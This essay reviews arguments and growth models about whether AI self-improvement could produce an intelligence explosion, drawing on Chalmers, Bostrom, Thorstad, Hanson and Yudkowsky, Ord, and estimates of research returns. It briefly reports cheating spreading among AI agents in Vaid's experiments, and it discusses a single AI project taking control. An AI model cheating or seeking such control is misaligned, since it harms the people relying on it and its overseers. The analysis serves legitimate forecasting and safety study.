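The step to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, then after 49 generations the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. But Chalmers also considers how the thesis might fail, with a gain of 10% followed by gains of 5%, 2.5% and so on. In that case, the machines improve forever but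 never become more than about 21% more intelligent than the first.

Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis is thin. He suggests that a fairly small advantage in design ability over the average person allowed the computing pioneer Alan Turing to design a computer, while the average person designs nothing important. In a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers wrote that his argument might depend largely on the thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on it.

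The reply also includes a parody he heard from a teacher. A "superteacher" could teach people to be better teachers, who could do the same for others, so there should be a "teaching explosion". Chalmers suggests that the limits of the human brain may prevent this. Designers can give a machine a bigger brain, so the parody doesn't refute Good's argument, but it illustrates that a loop can exist without producing an explosion.

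Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is motivation. People, or the machines themselves, might decide not to build more intelligent machines. If Bostrom is right that agents want to keep their goals, a paperclip machine would face the problem its makers failed to solve, which is how to make a more intelligent machine share its maker's goals. It would then have a reason not to build a successor until it was confident that the successor would also want paperclips.

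Even if intelligence levelled off, machines might keep getting faster. Chalmers imagines a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) treats such a speed explosion as separate from an intelligence explosion, and points out that minds that all sped up together would experience progress at a normal pace. People who hadn't sped up would still see progress accelerate.

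### Bostrom's formula

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom put the question of returns into a formula:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

*Optimisation power* is the amount of effort, adjusted for quality, that goes into making a system more intelligent. *Recalcitrance* is how much effort each further gain takes. If both double, the system improves at the same rate as before.

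Bostrom expects optimisation power to rise when machines reach human level, because they will attract money and attention. It would rise faster after the *crossover*, his term for the point when the system does most of the work of improving itself. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* uses Google to illustrate how far an ordinary product can be from crossover. If Google made finding things online 10% faster, and its employees spent about 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company would save only 0.05% of its working time, so its next improvement would arrive hardly any sooner.

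After the crossover, the outcome depends on how recalcitrance changes. Suppose that doubling a system's intelligence also doubles its optimisation power, and that the first doubling takes a year.

| Each time intelligence doubles, recalcitrance | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time for ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halves | 6 months | 3 months | Just under 2 years |
| Stays the same | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
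| Rises by 10% | 1.1 years | 1.2 years | 16 years |
| Doubles | 2 years | 4 years | 1,023 years |
| Quadruples | 4 years | 16 years | About 350,000 years |

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, correctly points out that if recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is only linear and there is no explosion. A slower rise in recalcitrance might not prevent one. If the first doubling of intelligence took a month and recalcitrance rose by 10% with each doubling, ten doublings would take about 16 months. The system would then be about a thousand times as intelligent as it was at the start, assuming intelligence can be measured that way.

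Benthall also argues that recalcitrance must eventually become very high for prediction, which is a large part of intelligence. A system's calculations can't be better than perfectly accurate, and they can't run faster than its hardware allows. Nor can it sensibly improve its starting assumptions without new data, which has to come from the outside world. But these limits would prevent an explosion only if machines hit them early, and AI companies keep supplying new hardware and data.

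Bostrom thinks the move from human-level AI to superintelligence will probably take between minutes and years, though he doesn't rule out decades. He expects low recalcitrance, meaning that the machine would be easy to improve further, partly because a human-level machine could quickly read the whole internet. Its developers could also buy it much more hardware, or a single missing insight might suddenly make everything else work. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asked why a machine that could read so fast wouldn't already have read most of the internet on its way to human level. It was a good question, because language models now get much of the internet in pretraining, at the start of their development. The gains Bostrom describes are real, but developers have already used many of them.

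### Thorstad's objections

The most thorough attack on the argument is Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He disputes the claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence, and that a period of fast growth isn't enough because fast growth often slows down. For example, world population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

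One of Thorstad's reasons for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody replaces the fish. You catch the easiest fish first, and each later catch takes longer. Computer chips followed this pattern, because keeping up their regular doublings took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because the remaining ideas would be harder to find no matter who was looking.

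Another reason is that a single slow step can hold up everything else. If a research project takes 100 days and AI eliminates 90 of them, the project still takes ten days, so it is only ten times faster, however clever the AI is. Some of these steps are physical, such as mining materials, building factories and generating power. The transistors in the best chips are also only about ten atoms wide, which leaves little room to shrink them.

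Thorstad also argues that ability grows more slowly than the resources used to produce it. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in performance. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

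These are good reasons to doubt that growth would continue through many orders of magnitude, but they are less convincing against a shorter burst. A tenfold speed-up would fit five years of progress into six months, which meets Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion. Thorstad himself accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Nobody knows whether superintelligence is that close, partly because intelligence has no agreed unit.

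The fishing comparison also leaves out the feedback loop. If every catch paid for more boats, the total catch could keep rising even as each fish became harder to find. The table shows this happening when recalcitrance rises by 10% per doubling. Whether effort grows faster than difficulty depends on numbers the comparison can't provide.

Thorstad's point about linear performance depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in odds. Chalmers had noticed a similar problem in his own argument, which works only with some measures of intelligence. He suggests replacing intelligence with an ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and asking separately whether the abilities we care about would improve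 with it. This makes the argument easier to test, though a machine could become an excellent programmer without getting much better at medicine or persuasion.

### What is left of Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments

Thorstad is at his best when he examines particular arguments for an explosion, such as Chalmers's use of Turing as an example. He objects that Turing is a single case from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so the example is weak evidence about whether returns would last over dozens of generations of machines. It also confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer. Chalmers can avoid the confusion by talking only about design ability, but then it is no longer obvious that the difference between Turing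 and an average person was small.

Bostrom's fastest calculation assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, as in the top row of the table. Intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Bostrom supports the assumption with the history of computing, in which capacity doubled about every 18 months. Each doubling added twice as much capacity as the one before, so if researchers' effort stayed constant, recalcitrance must have been falling.

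Thorstad replies that the effort rose steeply instead of staying constant, and that capacity isn't the same as intelligence. Both replies seem right. Bostrom's calculation still correctly describes what would happen if recalcitrance fell, but the history of chips gives no reason to expect it to fall.

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) develops the worry about bottlenecks with a model of scientific search. A researcher repeatedly picks an idea from a pool and tests it. In the model, intelligence is the chance of identifying the best available idea instead of picking at random. Suppose this chance is 90% for a superintelligence and 10% for an ordinary researcher, and that one idea in ten is productive. The superintelligence then picks a productive idea 91% of the time and the ordinary researcher 19% of the time, so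 the superintelligence is about 4.8 times as fast. Its advantage grows as productive ideas become rarer, but can never exceed a factor of nine.

That ceiling comes partly from how the model defines intelligence. It generously assumes that an ordinary researcher still has a 10% chance of spotting the best idea when only one idea in a million is any good. It also ignores that a superintelligence might invent tests that need fewer resources. The argument that testing time limits progress is more robust. In Luuk's simulations, even an agent that always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time when tests were slow and physical, compared with 9.4 when they were fast and digital. Luuk accepts that digital work largely escapes this bottleneck. AI research is mostly digital, but a training run can still take months, so it falls somewhere between these two cases.

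### One project or a whole economy

Even if machine intelligence took off, it might not do so in one place. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in blog posts in late 2008, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI project could race ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson thought it much more likely that AI would speed up growth across an economy in which many groups trade and copy each other's ideas.

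In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to compound interest. A friend buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year and plans to spend the $500, so his income never grows. If he could reinvest every payment at the same 5%, he would be earning more than $5,700 a year after 50 years. Yudkowsky thought most human progress had been like spending the interest, because better tools didn't improve the brains that made them, and that an AI that could redesign itself would reinvest all its gains.

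Hanson asked why the same argument didn't apply to other tools. Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer, had proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would rapidly improve itself, and no project took over the world that way. Yudkowsky agreed that a self-improvement loop could stop. In comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he gave the example of compilers, which translate a programmer's code into machine instructions. A compiler can make its own code run faster, but a faster compiler isn't better at finding improvements, so the process stops. Hanson replied that it was an open question which sorts of AI would do better.

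Yudkowsky argued in *Recursive Self-Improvement* that a process that improves itself should either flatline or improve explosively ("FOOM"), and was extremely unlikely to improve at anything like a human pace. This seems overconfident, because progress in the table can take two, 16 or a thousand years depending on how recalcitrance changes, and the formula doesn't rule out the middle of that range.

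So far, AI seems to have developed more as Hanson expected. Several companies have built powerful language models, using large amounts of other people's writing and hardware from outside suppliers, and no lone project has left the rest far behind. But Yudkowsky expected the jump to come later, and in his post *Hard Takeoff* he predicted a discontinuity when an AI understands how to do AI theory as human researchers do. If one company reached that point six months before its closest rival and then progressed ten times as fast, it would have made five years' worth of progress at the old rate by the time the rival reached it. The gap would be smaller if the rival could copy the leader's methods or rent its systems, which is roughly Hanson's point.

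Hanson also thought Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to matter, since rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce superintelligence anyway. Chalmers answered that three IQ points a decade adds up to only 90 points in three centuries, far less than the gap between a mouse and a person. He thought economic and cultural growth was perhaps more powerful, but saw little reason to expect it to produce a gain that large within centuries either.

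### A society instead of a single mind

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of cooperation. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do what none of their members could do alone. Sumerian grain accounting worked even though the scribe who kept the accounts didn't understand what they did for the economy. The three authors expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents, not from a single mind outpacing everyone else.

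They find a similar pattern inside individual AI systems. Models such as DeepSeek-R1, which write out their reasoning before they answer, produce something like a debate, with different voices that question and correct each other. This behavior emerged even though training rewarded only accurate answers. Prompting the models to do this more helped with hard problems.

This finding fits the social picture less well than it seems to. If one model can hold a whole debate internally, it might gain many of the benefits of a society on its own. A company could also run a million copies of one model, all with the same training and perhaps the same hidden flaw. Those copies would be a society in one sense, but with much less variety than a city.

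A social explosion could also be fast and indifferent to people. Markets already produce results that no trader intended, and in Vaid's experiments cheating spread among AI agents that rarely cheated alone. To address this sort of problem, Evans and colleagues propose AI institutions that check each other, such as a labour department's AI that audits a company's hiring system. Their argument weakens the assumption that a single machine will take control. It gives much less reason to expect slow progress, and they say that in a real sense the explosion is already here.

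### Sixty years without an explosion

A simpler objection is that nobody has ever seen an intelligence explosion. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, writes that sixty years after Good's paper there were "exactly zero instances" of what Good described. El Louadi adds that attempts at self-improvement had produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and that people had devised every major advance in AI design between 2023 and 2025.

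Good predicted what would happen once a machine could design machines better than people can. For nearly all of the sixty years since, no machine came close. The delay is evidence against his forecast of when such a machine would exist, but hardly any evidence against his claim about what would happen next.

El Louadi's figures on costs don't settle the matter either. Between 2021 and 2025, yearly spending on AI research and development rose towards $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 percentage points to 3.6. But a model that already scores 90% can't gain another 16 points. El Louadi also assumes that if an explosion is coming, each improvement should take less effort than the last. In Bostrom's formula, progress can still be very fast when each improvement takes somewhat more effort, as long as the machines supply that effort.

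The complaint is also already partly outdated. El Louadi listed recursive self-improvement as "unobserved" in November 2025, but in the broad sense it is now ordinary practice at AI companies. The stronger claim, that self-improvement can now drive runaway progress without more people or hardware, remains unconfirmed. Faster progress alone wouldn't confirm it, because companies have also been spending far more on chips and staff. But the lack of an explosion will be stronger evidence from now on. If AI does most AI research for several years and progress is no faster than the extra spending would explain, that will be serious evidence against Good's argument.

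## What mathematical models say an explosion would require

In Bostrom's formula, an explosion depends on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty of further progress, but the formula doesn't specify how fast either one grows. Economists have a more specific equation, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how new ideas accumulate. Many recent models of an intelligence explosion adapt it to AI research. Chan and colleagues write it as

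dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where ^ means "to the power of".

The letter A stands for software quality, meaning how much capability AI software gets from a fixed amount of compute. If a better training method produces an equally good model with half the compute, A has doubled. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A rises. E is research effort, such as the number of researchers.

λ (lambda) sets how much extra researchers add. With a λ of 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. With a λ of 0.5, they make it only about 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. β (beta) sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find. With a β of 1 and a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A takes twice as long as the one before.

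A can still double at regular intervals if the number of researchers keeps growing. If that number doubles every two years and λ/β is 1.5, A eventually doubles 1.5 times every two years. Chan and colleagues call λ/β the returns to research effort, or r. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains why r matters so much in the conventional model. If software quality has historically grown faster than the research effort put into it, the same returns should produce an explosion once software does the research.

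### When software does the research

Suppose AI systems have taken over all AI research. If their software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so research effort grows in proportion to A. Replacing E with kA, where k is a constant, gives

dA/dt = k^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Each time A doubles, the remaining improvements become harder to find, which alone would make the next doubling take 2^β times as long. But there are also twice as many AI researchers, who together work 2^λ times as fast. The next doubling therefore takes 2^β ÷ 2^λ times as long as the last. If λ is larger than β, meaning r is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the one before and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, the doublings get longer and progress slows. If r is exactly 1, A grows exponentially.

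For example, if λ is 1 and β is 0.5, each doubling of A makes the next doubling 1.4 times as hard, but twice as many researchers are working on it, so it takes 71% as long.

Ord uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β rather than the ratio λ/β. The threshold is the same, because the exponent is above 1 exactly when the ratio is. The two can otherwise differ, so if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 but the exponent is 1.2.

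The assumption that effort grows in proportion to A is safest when A measures how efficiently a given system runs. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, provided that expert-level systems need no more computing power than today's. This estimate could be off by about a factor of ten in either direction.

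When A measures training efficiency, a rise in A gives a company better researchers rather than more of them, and nobody knows how to convert one into the other. Chan and colleagues call their assumption about this conversion "potentially questionable". It could be too pessimistic, since a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. Ord points out that a model in which A is efficiency describes an explosion of labour, but not yet one of intelligence.

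### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, averages of estimates from three areas of AI research. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly how long software improvements have recently taken to double training efficiency. Each doubling makes the next one about 2.01 times as hard but the workforce about 2.64 times as fast, so each takes 76% as long as the one before.

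| Doublings completed | Software quality, compared with the start | Length of the latest doubling | Time since the start | Pace, compared with the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 times | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 1.3 times |
| 3 | 8 times | 2.6 months | 11 months | 2.3 times |
| 6 | 64 times | 1.2 months | 15 months | 5 times |
| 9 | 512 times | 0.5 months | 17 months | 11 times |

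After about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so what used to be a year's progress takes about five weeks. If the equation continued to hold, A would become infinite at about 19 months, with all the remaining doublings happening in the last two months. The pattern would have to break before then, and the result is more believable for the first few doublings than for later ones.

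The 17 months begin when AI has fully automated AI research. The calculation leaves out any shortage of compute or data and assumes that λ and β keep the values they had when people did the research. Its starting pace, which is the recent pace of progress, is conservative, because replacing a few thousand researchers with the equivalent of millions might greatly increase that pace on the first day.

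The λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.64 times as fast. Jones's version of the equation doesn't allow a λ above 1, since extra researchers are expected to get in each other's way. One possible reason for the high value is that compute grew rapidly during the period the estimates cover. Chan and colleagues warn that some gains credited to research may have come from compute, in which case r would be lower when compute is fixed. But the result doesn't require a λ above 1. With λ at 1 and β at 0.72, r is about 1.39, and progress becomes ten times as fast after 23 months.

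A more basic doubt is whether the equation applies to workforces of this size. Researchers have tested such equations against growth of a few percent a year. Epoch AI argues that limits on how much research can happen in parallel could delay an explosion. For example, if the choice of a second experiment depends on the result of the first, a million extra researchers can't start the second any sooner.

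### What the equation leaves out

Chan and colleagues discuss five kinds of friction: diminishing returns, compute, data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a long time. Their calculation includes only diminishing returns, through λ and β.

A shortage of compute could slow progress if experiments have to grow along with the largest models, but the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Data may limit progress less in some fields than in others. The supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the current rate of progress, but models can train on mathematics and programming problems that a computer can mark. AI research has some of the same advantage because an AI system can change a model and measure whether the change helped, whereas testing a drug may require waiting for cells to grow.

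Tasks that resist automation are harder to assess, since nobody has good data on which ones they will be. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) shows that explosive growth is still possible despite these bottlenecks if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough. Whether automation will advance that fast is an empirical question.

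Their model also includes feedback loops that a software-only model leaves out. Better software can help people design better chips, which then run more AI researchers. AI also raises economic output, which pays for more research. Suppose, for example, that λ is 0.8 and β is 1. With software improvements alone, progress would slow down, and each doubling of software quality would take 15% longer than the last. Now suppose that each doubling also leads to 41% more compute, through better chip designs and extra revenue. There are then 2.83 times as many AI researchers, and together they work about 2.3 times as fast. Since the work is only twice as hard, the next doubling takes 87% as long as the last. Two loops could therefore cause an explosion together even if each is too weak to cause one alone.

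In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, which they calibrated to trends in AI progress, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI fully automates software research and only 5% of research in other sectors. But the simulation is simple, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists estimating the condition for self-sustaining acceleration with economic feedback as unfinished work. Chips and factories also take years to build, so the length of each feedback cycle matters.

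### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) showed that a continuous equation can reach infinity with few assumptions. He assumes that each fixed addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers by the same factor. While people add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially. If computers add the knowledge instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, speed becomes infinite at a finite date.

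*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, a later note by Moravec (2003), assumes that speed grows at a rate proportional to some power of itself. An exponent of 1 gives exponential growth. With any larger exponent, speed reaches infinity in finite time, taking one unit of time for an exponent of 2, ten for 1.1 and a hundred for 1.01. The equation for automated AI research has the same form, so it also reaches infinity in finite time if r is above 1.

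Ord argues that this is partly due to the equation people have chosen. If dA/dt equals A × log(A), for example, A grows faster than any exponential but is finite at every date. Ord's more important point is that AI systems don't improve continuously. A person or an AI has to build each system before it can help build the next, and Ord calls the time this takes the generation time.

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) contains an earlier sum similar to the halving sum in Yudkowsky's 1996 example. As Ord describes it, the generations also take two years, one year, half a year and so on, for a total of four years. The table compares this process with two others in which every generation takes two years. In one, each generation doubles A. In the other, the first generation multiplies A by 2, the second by 4, the third by 16 and the fourth by 256.

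| Time since the start | Each generation doubles A and takes half as long as the last | Each generation doubles A and takes two years | Each generation multiplies A by much more than the last and takes two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3½ years | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 years | Infinite | 4 | 8 |
| 8 years | – | 16 | 32,768 |
| 10 years | – | 32 | About 2 billion |

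The last column grows far faster than exponentially, but it is finite at every date, because only a finite number of generations have happened by then and each adds a finite amount.

Ord proves that growth in this kind of model is singular only if the generation times shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, and A grows without limit over those generations. The gains needn't get larger, since adding 1 to A each generation is enough to make it grow without limit.

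Singular growth requires the generation time to fall towards zero quickly enough for the total time to stay finite. If the second, third and fourth generations take a half, a third and a quarter as long as the first, and so on, the total time grows without limit, and no amount of improvement per generation can produce singular growth. If they instead take a quarter, a ninth and a sixteenth as long, and so on, the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the length of the first generation, and even tiny gains per generation can be enough.

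This makes singular growth much less likely than Moravec's equations suggest. An intelligence explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense remains nearly as likely, because growth doesn't have to become infinite to compress years of progress into months. The growth in the last column of the table is finite, but it would still alarm people living through it.

### How short could a generation get?

In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered how AI might shorten the time between its own generations. In their scenario, an AI system finds a way to make training slightly faster, so its successor arrives sooner and finds another speedup. If this continued indefinitely at a high enough rate, growth would reach a mathematical singularity, though they don't suggest that this could happen.

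*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note from the institute Forethought, concludes that three-month training runs would slow an explosion lasting only a year or two, but would not stop it. The calculation starts from a guess that software quality has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Each time the pace doubles, companies also have to halve the length of their training runs, or the runs will take up more and more of the development cycle. They can do this by using one doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time. The pace then doubles after six doublings of software quality instead of five, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

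That estimate assumes companies have been shortening their training runs gradually as progress speeds up. If full automation arrived suddenly, while runs were still long, the delay would be greater. Forethought's spreadsheet models start with software that doubles in efficiency about once a month and calculate how long it takes to reach infinity:

| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | Without retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
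| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

With a 100-day run, the process takes more than ten months except under very extreme assumptions. The spreadsheets leave out ways companies can improve a model without retraining it from scratch, such as giving it better tools. But the approach depends on shortening training by spreading it over more chips at once. If that stops working at some point, retraining could be a much bigger obstacle.

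Ord expects every route to reach a minimum time per loop eventually. An AI system can already rewrite the software that manages its tasks and tools in seconds, but it will soon run out of useful changes if the underlying model stays the same. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades.

A minimum generation time would limit the acceleration in Chan and colleagues' example. Suppose each generation doubles software quality and takes at least a month. The first six doublings would go as before, over about 15 months. After that, software quality would double every month, and progress would stay at 4.5 times its starting pace instead of passing ten. That pace would still make software about 4,000 times as good in a year, compared with about six times at the starting pace.

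Ord finds it quite plausible that progress would begin at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain, accelerate as AI shortened the generations, settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off as AI ran out of room to improve. Progress might level off well before AI reached the limits of intelligence itself, because of the kind of chips or algorithms in use, or because the training data lacked some important kinds of information.

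### Why a few good measurements wouldn't settle it

Measuring r for a year or two would not reliably show whether an explosion has begun, because values of r that produce almost the same growth over a short period can lead to very different futures. Take the automated equation with β at 1 and a first doubling of 4.5 months. If r is 1.05, the first three doublings take 13.0 months, and A becomes infinite after 11 years. If r is 0.95, they take 14.0 months, and A never becomes infinite. Real measurements of AI progress are much too noisy to separate these two cases reliably.

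More precise measurements wouldn't completely solve the problem, because whether growth is singular depends on the whole future relationship between A and its rate of growth, and the returns could rise or fall later. Even a growth rate that keeps rising doesn't prove that growth is singular. If A grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, this would be a sign of singular growth in many economists' models. But Ord shows that A could continue the pattern forever and still be finite at every date.

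He still counts a high measured return as some evidence for an explosion and a low one as some evidence against it. He also suggests tracking how returns change and how far generation times can fall, and perhaps requiring companies to report their generation times. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap, similarly notes that a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily shorten the next. It recommends measuring gains, time and resources together over several generations.

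Past data are also limited because they mostly come from periods when research effort and software quality both grew fairly steadily. A sudden, large increase in the number of AI researchers would be very different, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists measuring returns in that case as another open question.

### Infinite by which measure?

Some measures can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. A machine that fails once in a hundred tasks averages a hundred tasks between failures, and one that fails once in a million averages a million. If a machine never fails, the average is infinite, but its success rate has only risen to 100%.

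Ord makes the same point about the time horizon, a popular measure from METR, which evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. A model could have an infinite time horizon on the kinds of computer work METR tests and still be bad at learning from a few examples or having original ideas.

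Software efficiency has a similar limitation. With unlimited efficiency, a company could train and run AI systems as much as it liked, but more training might not help much in fields that have no clear way to grade answers. So even a completed explosion in software efficiency might fall short of superintelligence, which requires broad ability.

As with chess ratings, progress that looks exponential in A looks linear in the logarithm of A, so people who use the two scales can disagree about whether progress is accelerating. But they would agree about whether A becomes infinite at some date, because its logarithm would become infinite on the same date.

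### A plain tenfold speed-up

Much of the mathematics concerns the shape of the growth curve, but a speed-up can be dangerous without changing that shape. Ord gives the example of AI research that runs ten times as fast as it would have with human researchers alone. Growth doesn't become infinite, or even accelerate after the initial jump, but each year brings a decade's worth of progress.

Chan and colleagues point out that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish. If AI research were running ten times as fast, a safeguard that took two years would arrive after twenty years' worth of progress. Governments could speed up too, and Chan and colleagues recommend that they prepare emergency plans and find safe ways to use AI in their own work. But at that pace of research, a law that still takes two years to pass would come just as late whether r is above 1 or below it.

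## What past research data say about the strength of the loop

Thorstad's figure for computer chips comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020). Keeping up the chips' regular doublings took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. The paper found the same pattern in several fields, with steady progress generally needing more and more research. Chan and colleagues mention agriculture and drug development as well as hardware.

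The chip figures are less discouraging for an intelligence explosion than they look. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about 21.5 times in those 43 years, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or about 4.2 doublings. Each doubling of transistors therefore made the next one only about 14% harder, and r, the returns to research effort, was about 5. If every doubling had also doubled the number of chip researchers, research effort would have grown much faster than the difficulty.

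Making chips denser doesn't produce more chip researchers. Chan and colleagues also point out that Bloom's team measured effort by spending, which covers equipment as well as people, so r would be lower for extra researchers alone. Still, ideas can get harder to find for decades while r stays above the threshold for an explosion. The strength of the loop in AI depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find in that field.

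### Estimates for AI research

Ho and Whitfill (2025) give the most direct estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They compared the growth of software quality with the growth of research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9, so progress would accelerate in all three fields if AI did all the research and nothing else slowed it down.

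These estimates are very uncertain. Chan and colleagues report 90% intervals of 0.727 to 2.094 in one field, 0.380 to 2.708 in another and 1.069 to 3.212 in the third. Only the last lies entirely above 1. If doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of research, and the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, then five doublings take 11 months at the top of the second interval and 51 years at the bottom.

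Even these intervals may be too narrow, because they don't account for errors in the measure of research effort. Ho and Whitfill counted the unique authors who had published papers in each field. This leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas proved useful, and company researchers who don't publish. Unless their numbers grew at the same rate as the number of published authors, the estimate of r is wrong. Suppose that software quality triples every year while the number of authors doubles. Then r is about 1.6. But if the number of people who contributed was quadrupling, r is only 0.8, which is too low for an explosion.

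A bigger worry is that some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from growing compute. Tom Davidson of Forethought suggests that researchers may have been finding the easy ideas at each new scale of hardware. During a software-only explosion, the hardware would stay the same, so there would be no new scale with easy ideas to find.

Davidson illustrates the size of the problem with image recognition. Epoch AI estimated that software efficiency there doubled every nine months, while OpenAI, using a method that holds performance fixed, estimated 16 months. Slowing software progress by the same ratio would lower Ho and Whitfill's range from 1.2 to 1.9 down to about 0.7 to 1.1. This correction is crude, since the two image-recognition estimates may differ for other reasons, but it is large enough to matter.

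The estimates may also be too low, because most of them cover only pretraining and so miss better methods for later training and better tools for the finished model. Ho and Whitfill conclude that the debate rests on less reliable data than most people realise, and that experiments would improve it more than further analysis of old figures.

### Can researchers do without more compute?

An AI company that suddenly had a million automated researchers would still have a limited number of chips to test their ideas on. How much this matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), which measures how easily research labour can replace compute. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and a company can make up for a shortage of compute with more research labour, for instance by choosing its experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers soon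 add little without more compute.

Suppose labour and compute matter equally at today's levels. The table shows total research effort, compared with today, when the number of researchers rises and compute stays the same.

| σ | 100 times as many researchers | 10,000 times as many researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Just under 2 times the effort | Just under 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
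| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times |

In the top row, research effort can at most double, however many researchers there are. Software alone could then cause an explosion only if each improvement made the next one easier to find. But in that case human researchers could have set off an explosion by themselves, and they haven't.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how AI companies responded to the relative price of researchers and compute. They used 27 observations, each of one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If researchers get more expensive compared with compute, a company that can easily replace researchers with compute will use much more compute per researcher.

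The companies did this, and the estimate of σ was 2.58, which means that when the price of researchers doubled relative to compute, companies used about six times as much compute per researcher. On this estimate, a shortage of chips wouldn't prevent an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models, and their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

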